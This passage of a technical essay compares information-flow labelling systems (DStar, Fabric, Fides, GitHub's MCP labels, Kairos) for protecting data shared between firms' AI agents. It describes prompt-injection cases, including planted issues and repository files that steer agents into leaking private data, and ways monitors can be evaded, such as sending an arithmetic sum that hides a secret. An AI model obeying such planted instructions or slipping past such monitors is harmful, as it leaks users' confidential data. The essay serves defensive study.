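To test DStar, Zeldovich and colleagues built a web server that spreads its work over three kinds of machine. Front-end servers handle connections from browsers, application servers run the untrusted code, and data servers hold users' files and check their passwords. When a user logs in, the data server signs a delegation certificate that lets the front-end machine handle that user's categories for a few minutes. The front end then delegates to an application server. Every later chain of delegations includes the first short-lived certificate, so a hostile machine cannot prolong its access unless the data server's clock goes backwards.

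An attacker who takes over a front-end or application server can therefore harm only that server's current and recent users. Several employers, each with its own data server, could share such a service without having to trust it or one another with their whole payrolls.

The design also reduces the amount of code that can do serious damage. The application code has more than 680,000 lines and the process that handles encrypted connections has 340,000, but neither can disclose one user's data to another, even if it is malicious. The exporter has about 3,700 lines, not counting standard libraries, and an attacker who controlled it could read or corrupt everything the machine sends or receives through DStar.

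Zeldovich and colleagues compared the server with Apache, a standard web server, at generating a two-page PDF and at returning a small file.

| Configuration | PDFs per second | Time per PDF | Files per second | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache on Linux | 7.6 | 137 ms | 110.3 | 15.7 ms |
| HiStar server, one machine | 6.3 | 161 ms | 37.8 | 30.8 ms |
| DStar server, one machine | 5.2 | 194 ms | 17.0 | 63.0 ms |
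| DStar server, several machines | varies | 511 ms | varies | 345 ms |

On one machine, the DStar version produced about a third fewer PDFs per second than Apache but 85% fewer plain files, because each request has a fixed overhead that matters less when the job itself is slow. PDF output grew well with more machines. Signing a delegation certificate took 1.37 milliseconds and checking one took 0.012 milliseconds, so the cryptography takes little time if trust changes rarely. Two agents that exchange a few messages a minute would probably not notice delays of this size.

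### What a Fabric node may do

Fabric enforces labels mainly through its programming language, an extension of Jif. Programs work on objects, which are small records like those in Java. Storage nodes keep the objects, and worker nodes fetch copies and compute on them. Anyone can add a node, so the design assumes some nodes are hostile. Each node is a principal, and users express trust in a node by allowing it to act for them.

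An object's label determines which nodes may store it. If the label contains the confidentiality policy {Northfield: Calder}, the node must act for Northfield, the owner, or for Calder, the reader. The owner therefore either trusts the node or already allows it to read the data. Integrity policies follow the same rule, with writers in place of readers.

Liu and colleagues needed a second ordering of labels to express this. The usual ordering, ⊑, puts secret, untrusted data at the top because almost nobody can use it. The new one ranks data by how much a node must be trusted to hold it. Secret, trusted data is at the top because a bad node could both leak and corrupt it. Any node may hold public, untrusted data, which is at the bottom.

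A node's trustworthiness also limits what it can compute and how it can label the results. A storage node gives a copy of an object only to a worker that may read it, and accepts a change only from a worker it trusts to enforce the object's label. A worker runs code supplied by another node only if the code is written in Fabric and signed by a node the worker trusts. When a worker returns a result, the caller must assume the worker could have influenced it. Calder's worker can therefore return a fatigue strength with Calder's own guarantee, but not with the integrity policy {Northfield: Laboratory}, unless the worker acts for Northfield or the laboratory.

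### One remote call

Liu and colleagues illustrate the checks with a program that sends Alice's data to a machine called bob.cs.cornell.edu. The machine adds one to a number labelled {Alice: Bob} and returns it.

1. Alice's program looks up the worker by its host name. An X.509 certificate, the kind that secure websites use, connects the host name to a principal in Fabric.
2. The program tests whether the worker acts for Bob. The compiler accepts the call only because it comes after this test, since the number may go only to a machine that can read Bob's data.
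3. The compiler also checks that the worker may learn that the call happened at all, and that the label on the result allows for the worker's influence.
4. Bob's worker has no reason to trust the caller. The method is declared as one that only Alice's authority can start, so the worker checks that the calling machine acts for Alice. It also checks that the caller may see the result.
5. The method runs as part of the caller's transaction, a group of changes that take effect all together or not at all.

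Alice relies on a compiler she trusts. Bob's worker makes its own check when the call arrives, so it does not depend on Alice's machine having run that compiler.

These checks can stop useful work between computers that do not trust each other. In another example, a customer buys a plane ticket, but the bank and the airline both reject calls from the customer's computer because they do not trust it. The customer has to go through a broker that both trust, which must check and endorse the request. When the transaction finishes, messages pass up and down the chain of calls, so a worker does not learn which machines took part further down. A dishonest broker could take the payment without issuing the ticket, but only because the bank and the airline had trusted it.

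### Two Fabric applications

The application that best tested Fabric's labels was a shared calendar, which Liu and colleagues adapted from an earlier system. Users can keep their events on a storage node they trust, and the program can run on any worker they trust. The compiler forced the programmers to add checks wherever the program created a stored object or called another machine. Liu and colleagues did not report how fast the calendar ran.

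The Fabric paper reports timings for a partial port of a course-management system that Cornell used for more than 2,000 students. A page listing the students in a course took 91 milliseconds to load, compared with 485 in the production system and 21 in a plain Java version that kept everything in memory. The production system ran on faster hardware, but it also did more, since the port fully covered only five of its 35 main data classes. More importantly, the port used an intermediate language that has no information-flow labels, so these figures reflect the time spent on storage and transactions, not on checking labels. In a benchmark that reads through a database of 153,000 objects, Fabric took 840 milliseconds with full caches and plain Java took 66.

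### Who a compromised machine can harm

Both systems aim to guarantee that a compromised machine can harm only the data of principals who chose to trust it. Liu and colleagues say that a node can harm a user only to the extent that the user trusts it. Arden, George and colleagues, who extended Fabric in *Sharing Mobile Code Securely With Information Flow Control* (2012), call this the decentralised security principle. They point out that each label then has its own trusted computing base, which is the enforcement software on the nodes trusted with that label. A leak at a machine that Northfield never trusted should not expose Northfield's costs, however many other firms trusted that machine.

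But Northfield did trust Calder's server with the 40-euro cost. In DStar, Northfield had to obtain a delegation certificate for Calder's exporter before sending the cost. An exporter trusted with a category can pass that trust on, so Calder's exporter could sign a certificate for the sales team's server without asking Northfield. In Fabric, Northfield only had to name Calder as a reader. Calder's server can then store the cost because it acts for Calder, even though Northfield never allowed it to act for Northfield. Northfield's policy is enforced only as long as Calder keeps running Fabric. The guarantee holds in both cases, because the only firm harmed is one that chose to trust the machine.

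Short-lived certificates do not help much here. They work for the tax service because each user's file stays on the data server and is sent out only when the user logs in, so an attacker who breaks in an hour later should find little. Calder already has Northfield's cost of 40 euros. If the certificate expires tomorrow, Calder will receive no more figures under it, but it can keep that one until next year's tender.

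The systems would help Northfield more if Calder were honest but its agent were unreliable. Suppose Calder runs HiStar and a genuine exporter, and its bid agent reads an email with a planted instruction to forward Northfield's cost to the sales team. The agent's process has the cost category in its label but does not own it. The sales team's program lacks the category, so the operating system blocks the message even if the agent tries to send it. This is close to what DStar was built for, since it lets a reliable operating system contain unreliable code.

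The guarantee also limits the damage from a break-in. If Northfield creates a separate category for this bid, an attacker who takes over Calder's server gets the 40-euro cost and whatever other firms have entrusted to that server, but not the rest of Northfield's price list. Northfield could reduce its exposure further by keeping the cost on its own machine and letting Calder call a program there, since Fabric can move the computation to the data. That program could not safely return the bare total, because Calder could work out the cost by subtraction. The firms might instead use a broker like the one in the ticket example, but they would both have to trust it.

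### Sending, withholding and aborting

Even machines that enforce labels correctly can reveal secrets through their behaviour. When programs use such a path to communicate against the rules, security researchers call it a covert channel. An obvious one is whether a program sends a message at all. If Calder's agent messages a second supplier only when Northfield's cost is high, even a blank message reveals something about that cost, as does a quotation that Calder lowers only when the cost is low.

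DStar prevents this with its ordinary rule. Once a process has a secrecy category in its label, every message it sends has that category too, unless the process owns the category. The supplier's machine is not allowed to receive messages with that category. Fabric's compiler achieves a similar result by treating the fact that a call happened as part of the information in the call.

Replies can leak information too. If one process may send to another but not receive from it, a delivery receipt would let the second process signal back by accepting or refusing messages. DStar therefore sends messages one way, without receipts or guaranteed delivery. Asking another machine for its credentials could also reveal information, so the sender supplies all the certificates that an exporter needs. The exporter keeps almost no record of past messages, because a process could send a signal by using up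 memory.

Fabric had a leak of this kind in the way it finished transactions. Like many databases, it used two-phase commit, in which every participant first reports whether it can commit, and then all of them either commit or abort. If two transactions need the same data at the same time, one may have to abort, and the abort reveals to its participants that somebody else was using the data.

In *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling*, Sheff, Magrino and colleagues (2016) exploited this in a simulated hospital. Patsy, who may see HIV results, runs a program that reads a patient's address only if the patient is HIV-positive. Mallory may change addresses but may not see HIV results. She keeps updating a patient's address, and if an update aborts, she can infer that Patsy's program was reading the address and that the patient has HIV. The experiment ran for 90 minutes on one computer with a simulated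 network delay. Patsy's program read the address of a single HIV-positive patient about once a second, and Mallory received an abort roughly every 20 seconds. Sheff and colleagues had to tune the timing carefully, but they note that an attacker could run many of these attacks in parallel.

Their remedy, staged commit, divides a transaction into stages. An abort in one stage goes only to machines that are allowed to learn about the data in that stage, and a later stage cannot undo an earlier one. Patsy's program therefore has to read every patient's address before looking at the HIV result. The modified compiler rejected the original program. With the corrected program, Mallory was equally likely to see an abort whether or not the patient had HIV.

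Sheff and colleagues proved that no protocol, including staged commit, can securely schedule every set of transactions, even if each transaction is secure on its own. Their implementation protects only confidentiality, so a participant can still abort a rival's transaction to make its own go first. The researchers left checks against this to future work.

### Requests that reveal the computation

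A program can also leak a secret by asking for public data. Suppose Calder's bid program looks up the price of a cheaper alloy on a metal merchant's server only when Northfield's cost is high. The price list is public, but the merchant can see each request and learn something about the cost. Arden and colleagues call this a read channel.

DStar treats the request like any other message, so a program that has read the cost cannot send it to the merchant. The original Fabric did not control read channels when workers fetched objects from storage nodes. Arden and colleagues considered these channels much more dangerous once Fabric let strangers supply code, because an attacker could write a program to leak information through its requests.

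Each object also has a second label, an access label, which limits who may learn that a program has used the object. Only a node trusted to learn about every access may store the object. The compiler rejects a program that uses the object at a point where the access itself would reveal too much, and the worker checks the storage node again before fetching anything. Calder's program would have to either look up the alloy price in every case, before the secret affects what it does, or get the price list from a server that is allowed to know about the cost.

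### Timing and traffic

Neither system closes the timing channel. Fabric does not address timing, or what an eavesdropper can learn from the size and existence of encrypted messages. Sheff and colleagues also leave timing out, as do Arden and colleagues, who acknowledge that timing channels can carry a lot of information. During a Fabric transaction, machines pass along a list that shows which of them has the latest copy of each changed object. The length of this list could reveal how many objects a program has changed, so Fabric pads it with dummy entries up to a power of two. A program that changes *n* objects then leaks at most log₂ log₂ *n* bits through the list's length, or about 3.3 bits for 1,000 objects.

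Zeldovich and colleagues tried to keep covert channels out of DStar's interface, so a firm with stricter needs could add its own defences without changing the protocol. In their web server, for instance, the process that holds the private key starts each operation at the beginning of a fixed time slot and clears the processor's caches, so other programs cannot infer the key from the timing of these operations. But an observer on the network can see when encrypted packets travel and where they go. Hostile code on a HiStar machine could use this traffic to signal to a Linux machine on the same network.

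How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. Zeldovich and colleagues calculate that a payroll site could tolerate a covert channel of 1,000 bits per second, because leaking 100,000 records of 100 bytes each would take almost a day and somebody would probably notice. Northfield's unit cost is a whole number of euros below 64, so it fits in six bits, which the same channel could leak in six milliseconds.

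## GitHub's labels in the Model Context Protocol

DStar and Fabric protect data only if both firms run software built around labels. Few firms would replace an operating system, or rewrite their programs in a research language, to prepare one bid. Microsoft and GitHub have tried a less disruptive approach, adding labels to the messages that AI agents already exchange with tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The work began with Fides, an agent design that Costa and colleagues published in 2025. By June 2026, GitHub's MCP server could attach labels to the data it returned, and one of GitHub's agents could act on them.

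### How Fides labels a conversation

Fides keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels on everything in the agent's conversation so far.

1. The conversation starts with the instructions of the developer and the user, which Fides normally labels trusted and public.
2. A tool returns data with a label. Fides adds the data to the conversation and joins its label to the context label.
3. The model replies. Fides does not try to work out which messages influenced the reply, so the reply takes the label of the whole conversation.
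4. If the reply requests a tool call, the monitor compares the label with the tool's policy before the tool runs. A consequential action needs a trusted label. A tool that sends data out may need every recipient to be a permitted reader.
5. If the check fails, the tool does not run. The agent receives a message about the violation and can try something else.

With these steps alone, one email from a stranger would make the context untrusted for the rest of the conversation. To avoid this, when part of a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, Fides stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model might see an email's date, with variable names in place of the subject and body.

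The model can pass the name to another tool, and Fides replaces the name with the content and the content's label just before the call. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the agent can do so without reading them. The decision to send is trusted because it came from the user, but the text of the emails is untrusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

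### A second model with no tools

Summarising the emails is harder because a model has to read them. Fides uses the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The main model plans and calls tools. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so a planted instruction can at most change what that model writes. Its answer goes into another variable, which the main model can pass on without reading it.

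Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the text contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar entry if it finds one. The agent uses the quarantined model to check for a request, and Fides restricts the output to true or false. The main model reads only that value. If it is true, the agent uses the quarantined model to extract the date and participants into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without the main model reading it.

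When an answer must be one of a fixed set of options, Costa and colleagues record its type in its label. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a true-or-false answer carries at most one bit and a choice of three at most about 1.6. A policy can let an untrusted one-bit answer influence an action while refusing untrusted text of any length, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit.

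A single bit can still be false. If Northfield's agent asks whether Calder's bracket is strong enough for the housing, and the report's strength figure came from a brochure, the answer "true" is as damaging as the figure.

The security guarantee covers only data that the agent sends directly, so somebody who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. DStar tried to close this gap, but Costa and colleagues accept it because a stricter rule would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

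### Tests on AgentDojo and WASP

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks across four simulated environments. They paired each task with every attack in its environment. Fides ran on GPT-4o with variables and a quarantined model, but without constrained answers, which few of the tasks needed.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
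|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks. With checks on, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

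The zeros depend on the labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that every label that mattered was correct, so the experiment could not show what happens when a label is wrong.

The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 20 successes against the ordinary agent with checks and three against Fides. Costa and colleagues inspected all of these by hand and rejected them. In some cases the monitor had blocked the call. In others the planted text had changed the wording of an answer but not which tools the agent called. Excluding the altered answers is reasonable in a study of hijacked agents, but a changed figure in a summary could ruin Northfield's housing. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision, but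 it would block more work.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates understate the benefit of labels, because an agent without them is safe only if somebody approves each consequential action. They counted the approvals each agent would need for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run, the same agent with labels needed 32.4, and Fides needed 18.8.

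Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, is a version of Fides that tells the model about the labels and policies and makes it justify opening a variable. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for Fides, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). No people took part in the tests, so the researchers assumed that a person would approve the calls in a successful task and refuse those that an attacker had caused.

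They also ran WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. Depending on the model, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases. The attackers never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's task was always to comment on a post or upvote it, and Prudentia could do either without reading any untrusted text.

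### Labels and policies in MCP messages

In these experiments, the researchers controlled the tools and wrote the labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, describes how a separate server can supply the labels. MCP messages have a field called `_meta` for optional extra information. Microsoft puts labels there, in the client's request to call a tool and in the server's result. Clients and servers that don't know about the labels can ignore them.

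Each label has an address in JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a structured message. In the same format, a request that includes Northfield's housing cost might contain this:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": {"confidentiality": "public", "integrity": "trusted"},
    "$.arguments.unit_cost": {
      "confidentiality": ["northfield-agent", "calder-bid-agent"],
      "integrity": "trusted"
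    }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign stands for the whole request, and the longer path identifies one argument. A label applies to everything nested inside the part it addresses, except where something inside has its own label. If neither a part nor anything containing it has a label, the part takes its label from its contents.

Servers can also advertise a policy with each tool, written in a policy language called Rego. Microsoft's example is for a tool that posts a message to a Teams channel. The policy works through these conditions in order:

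1. If the context is trusted, allow the call. This is a form of robust declassification, since no planted text can have caused the release.
2. Otherwise, ask the server who belongs to the channel, and allow the call if every member may read the message.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who would gain access.

The policy's last line denies the call. The policy would presumably reach it only if the member lookup failed, because once the list of members arrives, the condition for asking the user always holds.

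GitHub's server implements a simple version of this scheme, with one label for each whole result. On the client side, GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, keeps a context label and attaches it to each call. The CLI enforces its own built-in policies for some of the GitHub server's tools, but does not yet support other servers. Both features are experimental, and users have to switch them on. For servers that have no labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them, but somebody must first write a labelling function and choose a policy for each tool.

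### A public issue and a private repository

A GitHub repository stores a project's files, and an issue is a report or request that users attach to the repository. In 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found that a planted issue could make an agent leak private files. Willison describes the attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

In Microsoft's version, an outsider opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from `contoso/core`, a private repository, to appear in a comment. Alex, who has access to both, asks an agent to handle the issue. The labels develop as follows:

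| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex gives the task | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The agent reads a private file | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | | the monitor blocks the call |

Microsoft's policy lets agents finish work that stays within public repositories, because an agent that has read only public material has no secrets to leak. It also lets them finish work that stays within private repositories, because an agent that has read only trusted private files has read no planted instructions, as long as the "trusted" label is correct.

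### Two emails with one common reader

Microsoft's second example involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not entitled to see them yet. The permitted readers of each email are the people who already have it, so after reading both, the agent's context has the label

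{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent has to ask Alex before replying to Marco, because Marco is not in the set. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply without approval.

The rule is imprecise. After reading Marco's email, the agent would need approval even to answer Priya about her own figures, because she is not in the set {Alex} either. An agent that kept the two emails in separate variables could avoid needing that approval.

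Taking the permitted readers from the list of recipients also captures little of what the sender wants. If Northfield emails the 40-euro cost to Calder's bid agent and copies in Calder's project manager, both become permitted readers, but the label doesn't limit use of the figure to this bid.

### Who can write to a private repository

GitHub's labels are a useful test because GitHub has published the rules behind them. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation of the package that defines the labels, files in a public repository are untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them, while files in a private repository are trusted because only collaborators, the people the owner has let in, can get changes accepted.

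Suppose Northfield keeps its bid documents in a private repository and gives an outside contractor write access to update the drawings. The contractor, or someone who has stolen their password, edits the project's introductory file to include an instruction for any agent to copy the cost sheet into a comment on Northfield's public repository.

1. Northfield's agent reads the file. GitHub's server labels it trusted and private.
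2. The agent follows the line and reads the cost sheet, which has the same label. The context is still trusted.
3. The agent asks to post the comment. A policy that blocks only contexts that are both untrusted and private does not apply. Under the rule in the Teams example, a trusted context is a reason to allow the call, since the monitor assumes that the user intended it.

The wrong label therefore does more harm than no protection if the agent would otherwise have asked for approval. Only collaborators can change the file, as the label implies, but that doesn't make every collaborator's text safe for the agent to obey. GitHub's label has only two values and can't include names. Under the decentralised label model, Northfield could have named the contractor as a possible writer and decided for itself how far to trust the file.

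The result also depends on where the contractor writes. The package labels issues untrusted even in private repositories, because an attacker could control their contents, so the monitor would have caught the same line in an issue. A later version documented on pkg.go.dev keeps this rule. Microsoft built the feature with GitHub, but its post describes both files and issues from private repositories as trusted.

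Text can also gain a trusted label when it is copied. If an employee pastes part of a public issue into a file in a private repository, the next agent to read the file receives that text as trusted. An agent could cause the same change by saving a summary there, unless its monitor treats saving as a consequential action. GitHub's label depends only on whether the repository is private, so the earlier label is lost. Myers and Liskov feared a similar loss for data that leaves a system and comes back through a different channel.

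### Wrong and missing labels

Honest engineers can also get a label wrong. A search on GitHub may return issues from several repositories at once, so their labels must be combined into one. The first version of the code labelled a mixture of public and private issues as public, which would have opened the private issues to everyone. *Add ifc label for issue_read tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) records the correction made after a colleague's review, which requires a reader of the combined result to be entitled to read every private repository in it.

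Reviewers at the same company, who could read the code, caught this mistake before the change was merged. Northfield, however, would see only the word "public" on a result from Calder's server.

If GitHub's server cannot find out whether a repository is private, it returns the data without a label. *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) explains that a failed lookup should not stop the user's work, because the label is "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet". That seems fair for an experiment, but the client then has to guess how to treat the data.

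One possibility is the default in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, which treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public, according to its documentation. Microsoft describes this as secure by default. That is true for integrity, because "untrusted" is the cautious label, but "public" is the least cautious label for confidentiality. If an agent with these defaults received an unlabelled private file, and had read nothing else private, a limit of "public" on its comment tool would not stop it from posting the file. Developers can change the default, and Copilot CLI may handle the case differently.

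### Labels from another firm's server

GitHub owns both its client and its server, so the client has some reason to trust the server. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, considers the case where the two have different owners. It discusses annotations, which are short descriptions that a server attaches to its tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Under the specification, annotations are hints, and clients are not to trust them unless they trust the server.

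When the project first discussed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. One answer is that it depends on whether the flag makes the client more or less careful. Northfield's agent can accept an "untrusted" or "private" label from Calder's server at little risk, but accepting "trusted" or "public" is risky because the agent may then drop precautions it needs.

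Northfield can build this into its own software by choosing a minimum label for each server and joining it to whatever the server sends:

label used = label from the server ⊔ Northfield's minimum for that server

If the minimum for Calder is "untrusted", Calder's claim that a fatigue result is trusted has no effect. Calder could still do some damage by falsely labelling every result with an empty list of readers, which would stop Northfield's agent from sending anything it derived from them. Northfield would notice that its agent had stopped working, but it might never notice a leak.

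The cost is the usual one of discounting a partner's data: Calder's measurement counts for no more than a stranger's email.

Policies from the server are a bigger problem. When Northfield's agent calls a tool at Calder, Northfield's data is at risk, but under Microsoft's scheme Calder may write the policy that determines whether the data is sent. The Teams policy also gets its list of channel members from the server that will receive the message, so Calder's server could return two names when twenty people read the channel. Northfield should therefore apply its own policy and treat Calder's as advice about Calder's additional requirements.

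Even an honest annotation can mislead across a trust boundary. As a shortcut for servers without labels, Microsoft suggests allowing any call to a tool that only reads data and does not reach outside systems. But Model Context Protocol notes that "outside" might mean beyond one computer or beyond a company's network. Calder could truthfully mark its price calculator as a read-only tool that reaches nothing outside, because it uses only Calder's machines. Those machines are outside Northfield, however, so if Northfield's agent used the shortcut, it would pass the 40-euro cost to the calculator without checking who may read it.

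A server that understands the labels on a request can carry them over from the arguments to the result. But the format gives Northfield no evidence that Calder's server does so, and a server that ignores the metadata can still accept the cost.

### What a reader list gives away

A confidentiality label that lists readers can itself reveal confidential information. Suppose Northfield adds its casting supplier to the readers of the housing cost so that the two can discuss it. If Calder receives the label along with the figure, it learns who the supplier is and might approach that firm before next year's tender. Lists of employees could also show who works on a project, and a name missing from a later message might mean that person has left.

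The context label reveals more, because it changes with what the agent has read. If Northfield's agent attached its context label to every call, as Copilot CLI does, Calder would see when the label changed from trusted to untrusted or when a new set of readers appeared, and might infer that the agent had just consulted another supplier. The Teams policy doesn't prevent this, because it checks who may read the message but doesn't check who may read the list of readers.

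GitHub has used both approaches. On 11 May 2026, pkg.go.dev's page for the package showed confidentiality as a list, which the code for a time filled with the login names of a repository's collaborators. A week later the list was gone. The server now sends the single word "private", and the client looks up the actual readers on GitHub when the agent is about to send something out. This keeps the names out of the label, though the documentation gives no reason for the change.

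A short marker also has drawbacks. It does not identify the repository, so a client that has read from two private repositories must remember which ones they were to work out who may read both. The client also looks up readers when it sends the data, so the permitted readers can change after the agent reads it. If Northfield adds a Calder employee to a repository on Tuesday, that person becomes a permitted reader of what the agent read there on Monday.

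Between rivals, the lookup itself could reveal a secret. If Calder's client had to ask Northfield whether Calder's sales manager may read the cost, Northfield would learn that Calder wanted to show the manager the figure. Arden and colleagues tried to control this read channel in Fabric. Northfield may welcome the warning, but it would have to reveal its own plans to Calder when it asked about Calder's data. DStar's labels reveal less than a list of names, although the certificates that go with them identify the trusted machines.

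### Experimental use and unfinished standards

Few firms have used labels day to day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 papers and 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Eight of the papers proposed some form of trust or data labelling, but none of the systems offered labelling. By contrast, 15 systems asked users to approve actions and 16 let them limit what the agent could reach.

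GitHub's support appeared a few weeks later and does not really contradict the count, because it is experimental and Wang and colleagues were looking for features that let users label data themselves. They attribute the lack of adoption to a mismatch between information-flow labels and the way people think about where data comes from. GitHub's users don't have to think about this, because the server assigns the labels. The survey also relied on public documents, so it could have missed labels that a company uses internally.

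Its categories are also a little uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite Fides as a system that uses a language model to judge whether data is leaking, but the monitor in Fides compares labels by fixed rules. The finding that nobody had deployed labelling for users looks sound, but it is weaker evidence about labels that software assigns and checks without users seeing them.

The obvious way to spread such labels would be to make them part of MCP. In November 2025, a contributor proposed SEP-1913, which would add trust and sensitivity annotations to requests and results. The contributor's summary appears on the page for a related proposal, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*. It lists marks for sensitive data, private data, data from the open world and signs of malicious activity, along with a record of where data came from. The marks could apply to single items in a list of search results, and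 sensitivity would persist as data moved through an agent's session.

The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project listed it with four others on related subjects. GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together after running into gaps in their own products. Under MCP's guidelines, a proposal remains a draft until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it. In July, MCP's documentation still linked to the proposed change itself, which suggests that it had not become part of the standard. Microsoft said in June that it would work with the MCP community towards a proposal for labels and policies.

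Two of the project's tests for new annotations show why agreement might be difficult. The first is whether the metadata field would do instead. It probably would if one organisation ran both ends, as GitHub does, but an ordinary client will not read a key it doesn't recognise. The second is whether the annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when true, the project wants it enforced elsewhere, for example by access controls or by the system that runs the tools. A "private" label could pass as a hint, since a client loses little by respecting it. A "trusted" label is closer to a contract, because an agent that relies on a false one may act on a planted instruction.

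Adoption would also leave the firms with several sets of labels to reconcile. GitHub's labels distinguish public from private, Microsoft's Teams example lists individual readers, and Agent Framework has a third level above private for personal data and passwords. There is no agreed way to translate between them. Northfield's and Calder's agents also communicate over A2A, not MCP. A label that Northfield's agent received from GitHub's server would reach Calder only if Northfield's software copied it into the A2A message and Calder's software was built to read it there.

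## Kairos: labelling from outside an agent whose workings are hidden

Fides and Copilot CLI can label an agent's conversation because they have access to all of it. Many firms will not have that access. A vendor may sell its agent as a closed product, and when the agent belongs to another firm, opaque execution in A2A hides its plans and prompts by design. In both cases, a firm sees only the agent's inputs and outputs.

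*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a closed agent that runs on the firm's own computer. The monitor requires no change to the agent. It labels whatever crosses the edge of the machine in which the agent runs, and allows or blocks the agent's actions there.

### A machine with three channels

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside: files in the working directory, network traffic, and the terminal where the user gives the task and receives the answer. A tool call and a script the agent has just written look the same to the monitor, because both reach it as file operations and network requests. A monitor that checks only tool calls would miss what the script does.

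The monitor can release an action, refuse it or defer it. Hempel and colleagues show why deferral is useful, using the example of an agent that sets up a software project by following an online guide. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the project. Refusing the hook would break many legitimate set-ups, but releasing it might leave malicious code behind. Kairos puts the hook in a copy of the directory that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on. When the hook runs, it tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor refuses that request, and Kairos discards the hook.

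An oracle, which may be a person, a rule engine or another language model, decides what happens to deferred actions. Kairos allows declassification or endorsement only through the oracle, which cannot overturn a refusal. Kairos can hold back a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply, but only if the agent doesn't need the real one. An agent that asks Calder's agent a question does need the real reply, so the oracle would have to decide before the question went out. Deferral would probably help less in a negotiation between firms than it does in programming.

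Hempel and colleagues claim that nothing the agent does takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is hostile, provided that there are no other channels and that the host computer and the model's provider are trustworthy. They make a separate claim about whether the monitor releases the right actions, which they can only test by measurement.

### Working out labels again at the boundary

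Before the agent starts, its operator writes a policy that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive sources and the clearance of each party that may receive data. Everything else counts as untrusted and public. Microsoft's Agent Framework has the same default, which is risky for secrets. If Calder sends its monthly capacity and Northfield's policy doesn't list Calder as a sensitive source, Kairos treats the figure as public. A label from Calder would make no difference, because Kairos takes its labels from the operator's policy.

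The monitor cannot see how the model turns its inputs into outputs, so it loses track of a label once the data enters the agent. It has to work out the label again when something leaves. For this it keeps one list of values that arrived from trusted sources and another of values that arrived from sensitive sources. It then checks each outgoing action in three steps:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, refuse it.
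2. Compare the values that steer the action, such as the recipient or the command, with the trusted list. Each must match an entry exactly, apart from capitals and spaces.
3. Search the whole action for anything on the sensitive list, and compare its sensitivity with the recipient's clearance.

The monitor releases the action if steps 2 and 3 both succeed, and defers it otherwise. The search for secrets is broader than the search for trusted values because failing to recognise a secret leaks it, while failing to recognise a trusted value only defers the action.

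Simple arithmetic can defeat this search. Suppose Northfield lists its cost sheet as sensitive and clears only Calder's bid agent to receive it. The monitor would defer a message to the laboratory that gave the unit cost as 40 euros. It would also defer a message saying that a test takes 40 hours, because the number matches. But if the agent adds Calder's 25 to the 40 and sends only the total, 65, it matches neither secret. Denning's join would have kept both restrictions on the sum. Matching can also cause a value to be labelled as trusted for the wrong reason. A recipient address suggested by Calder counts as trusted if it happens to appear in a trusted file.

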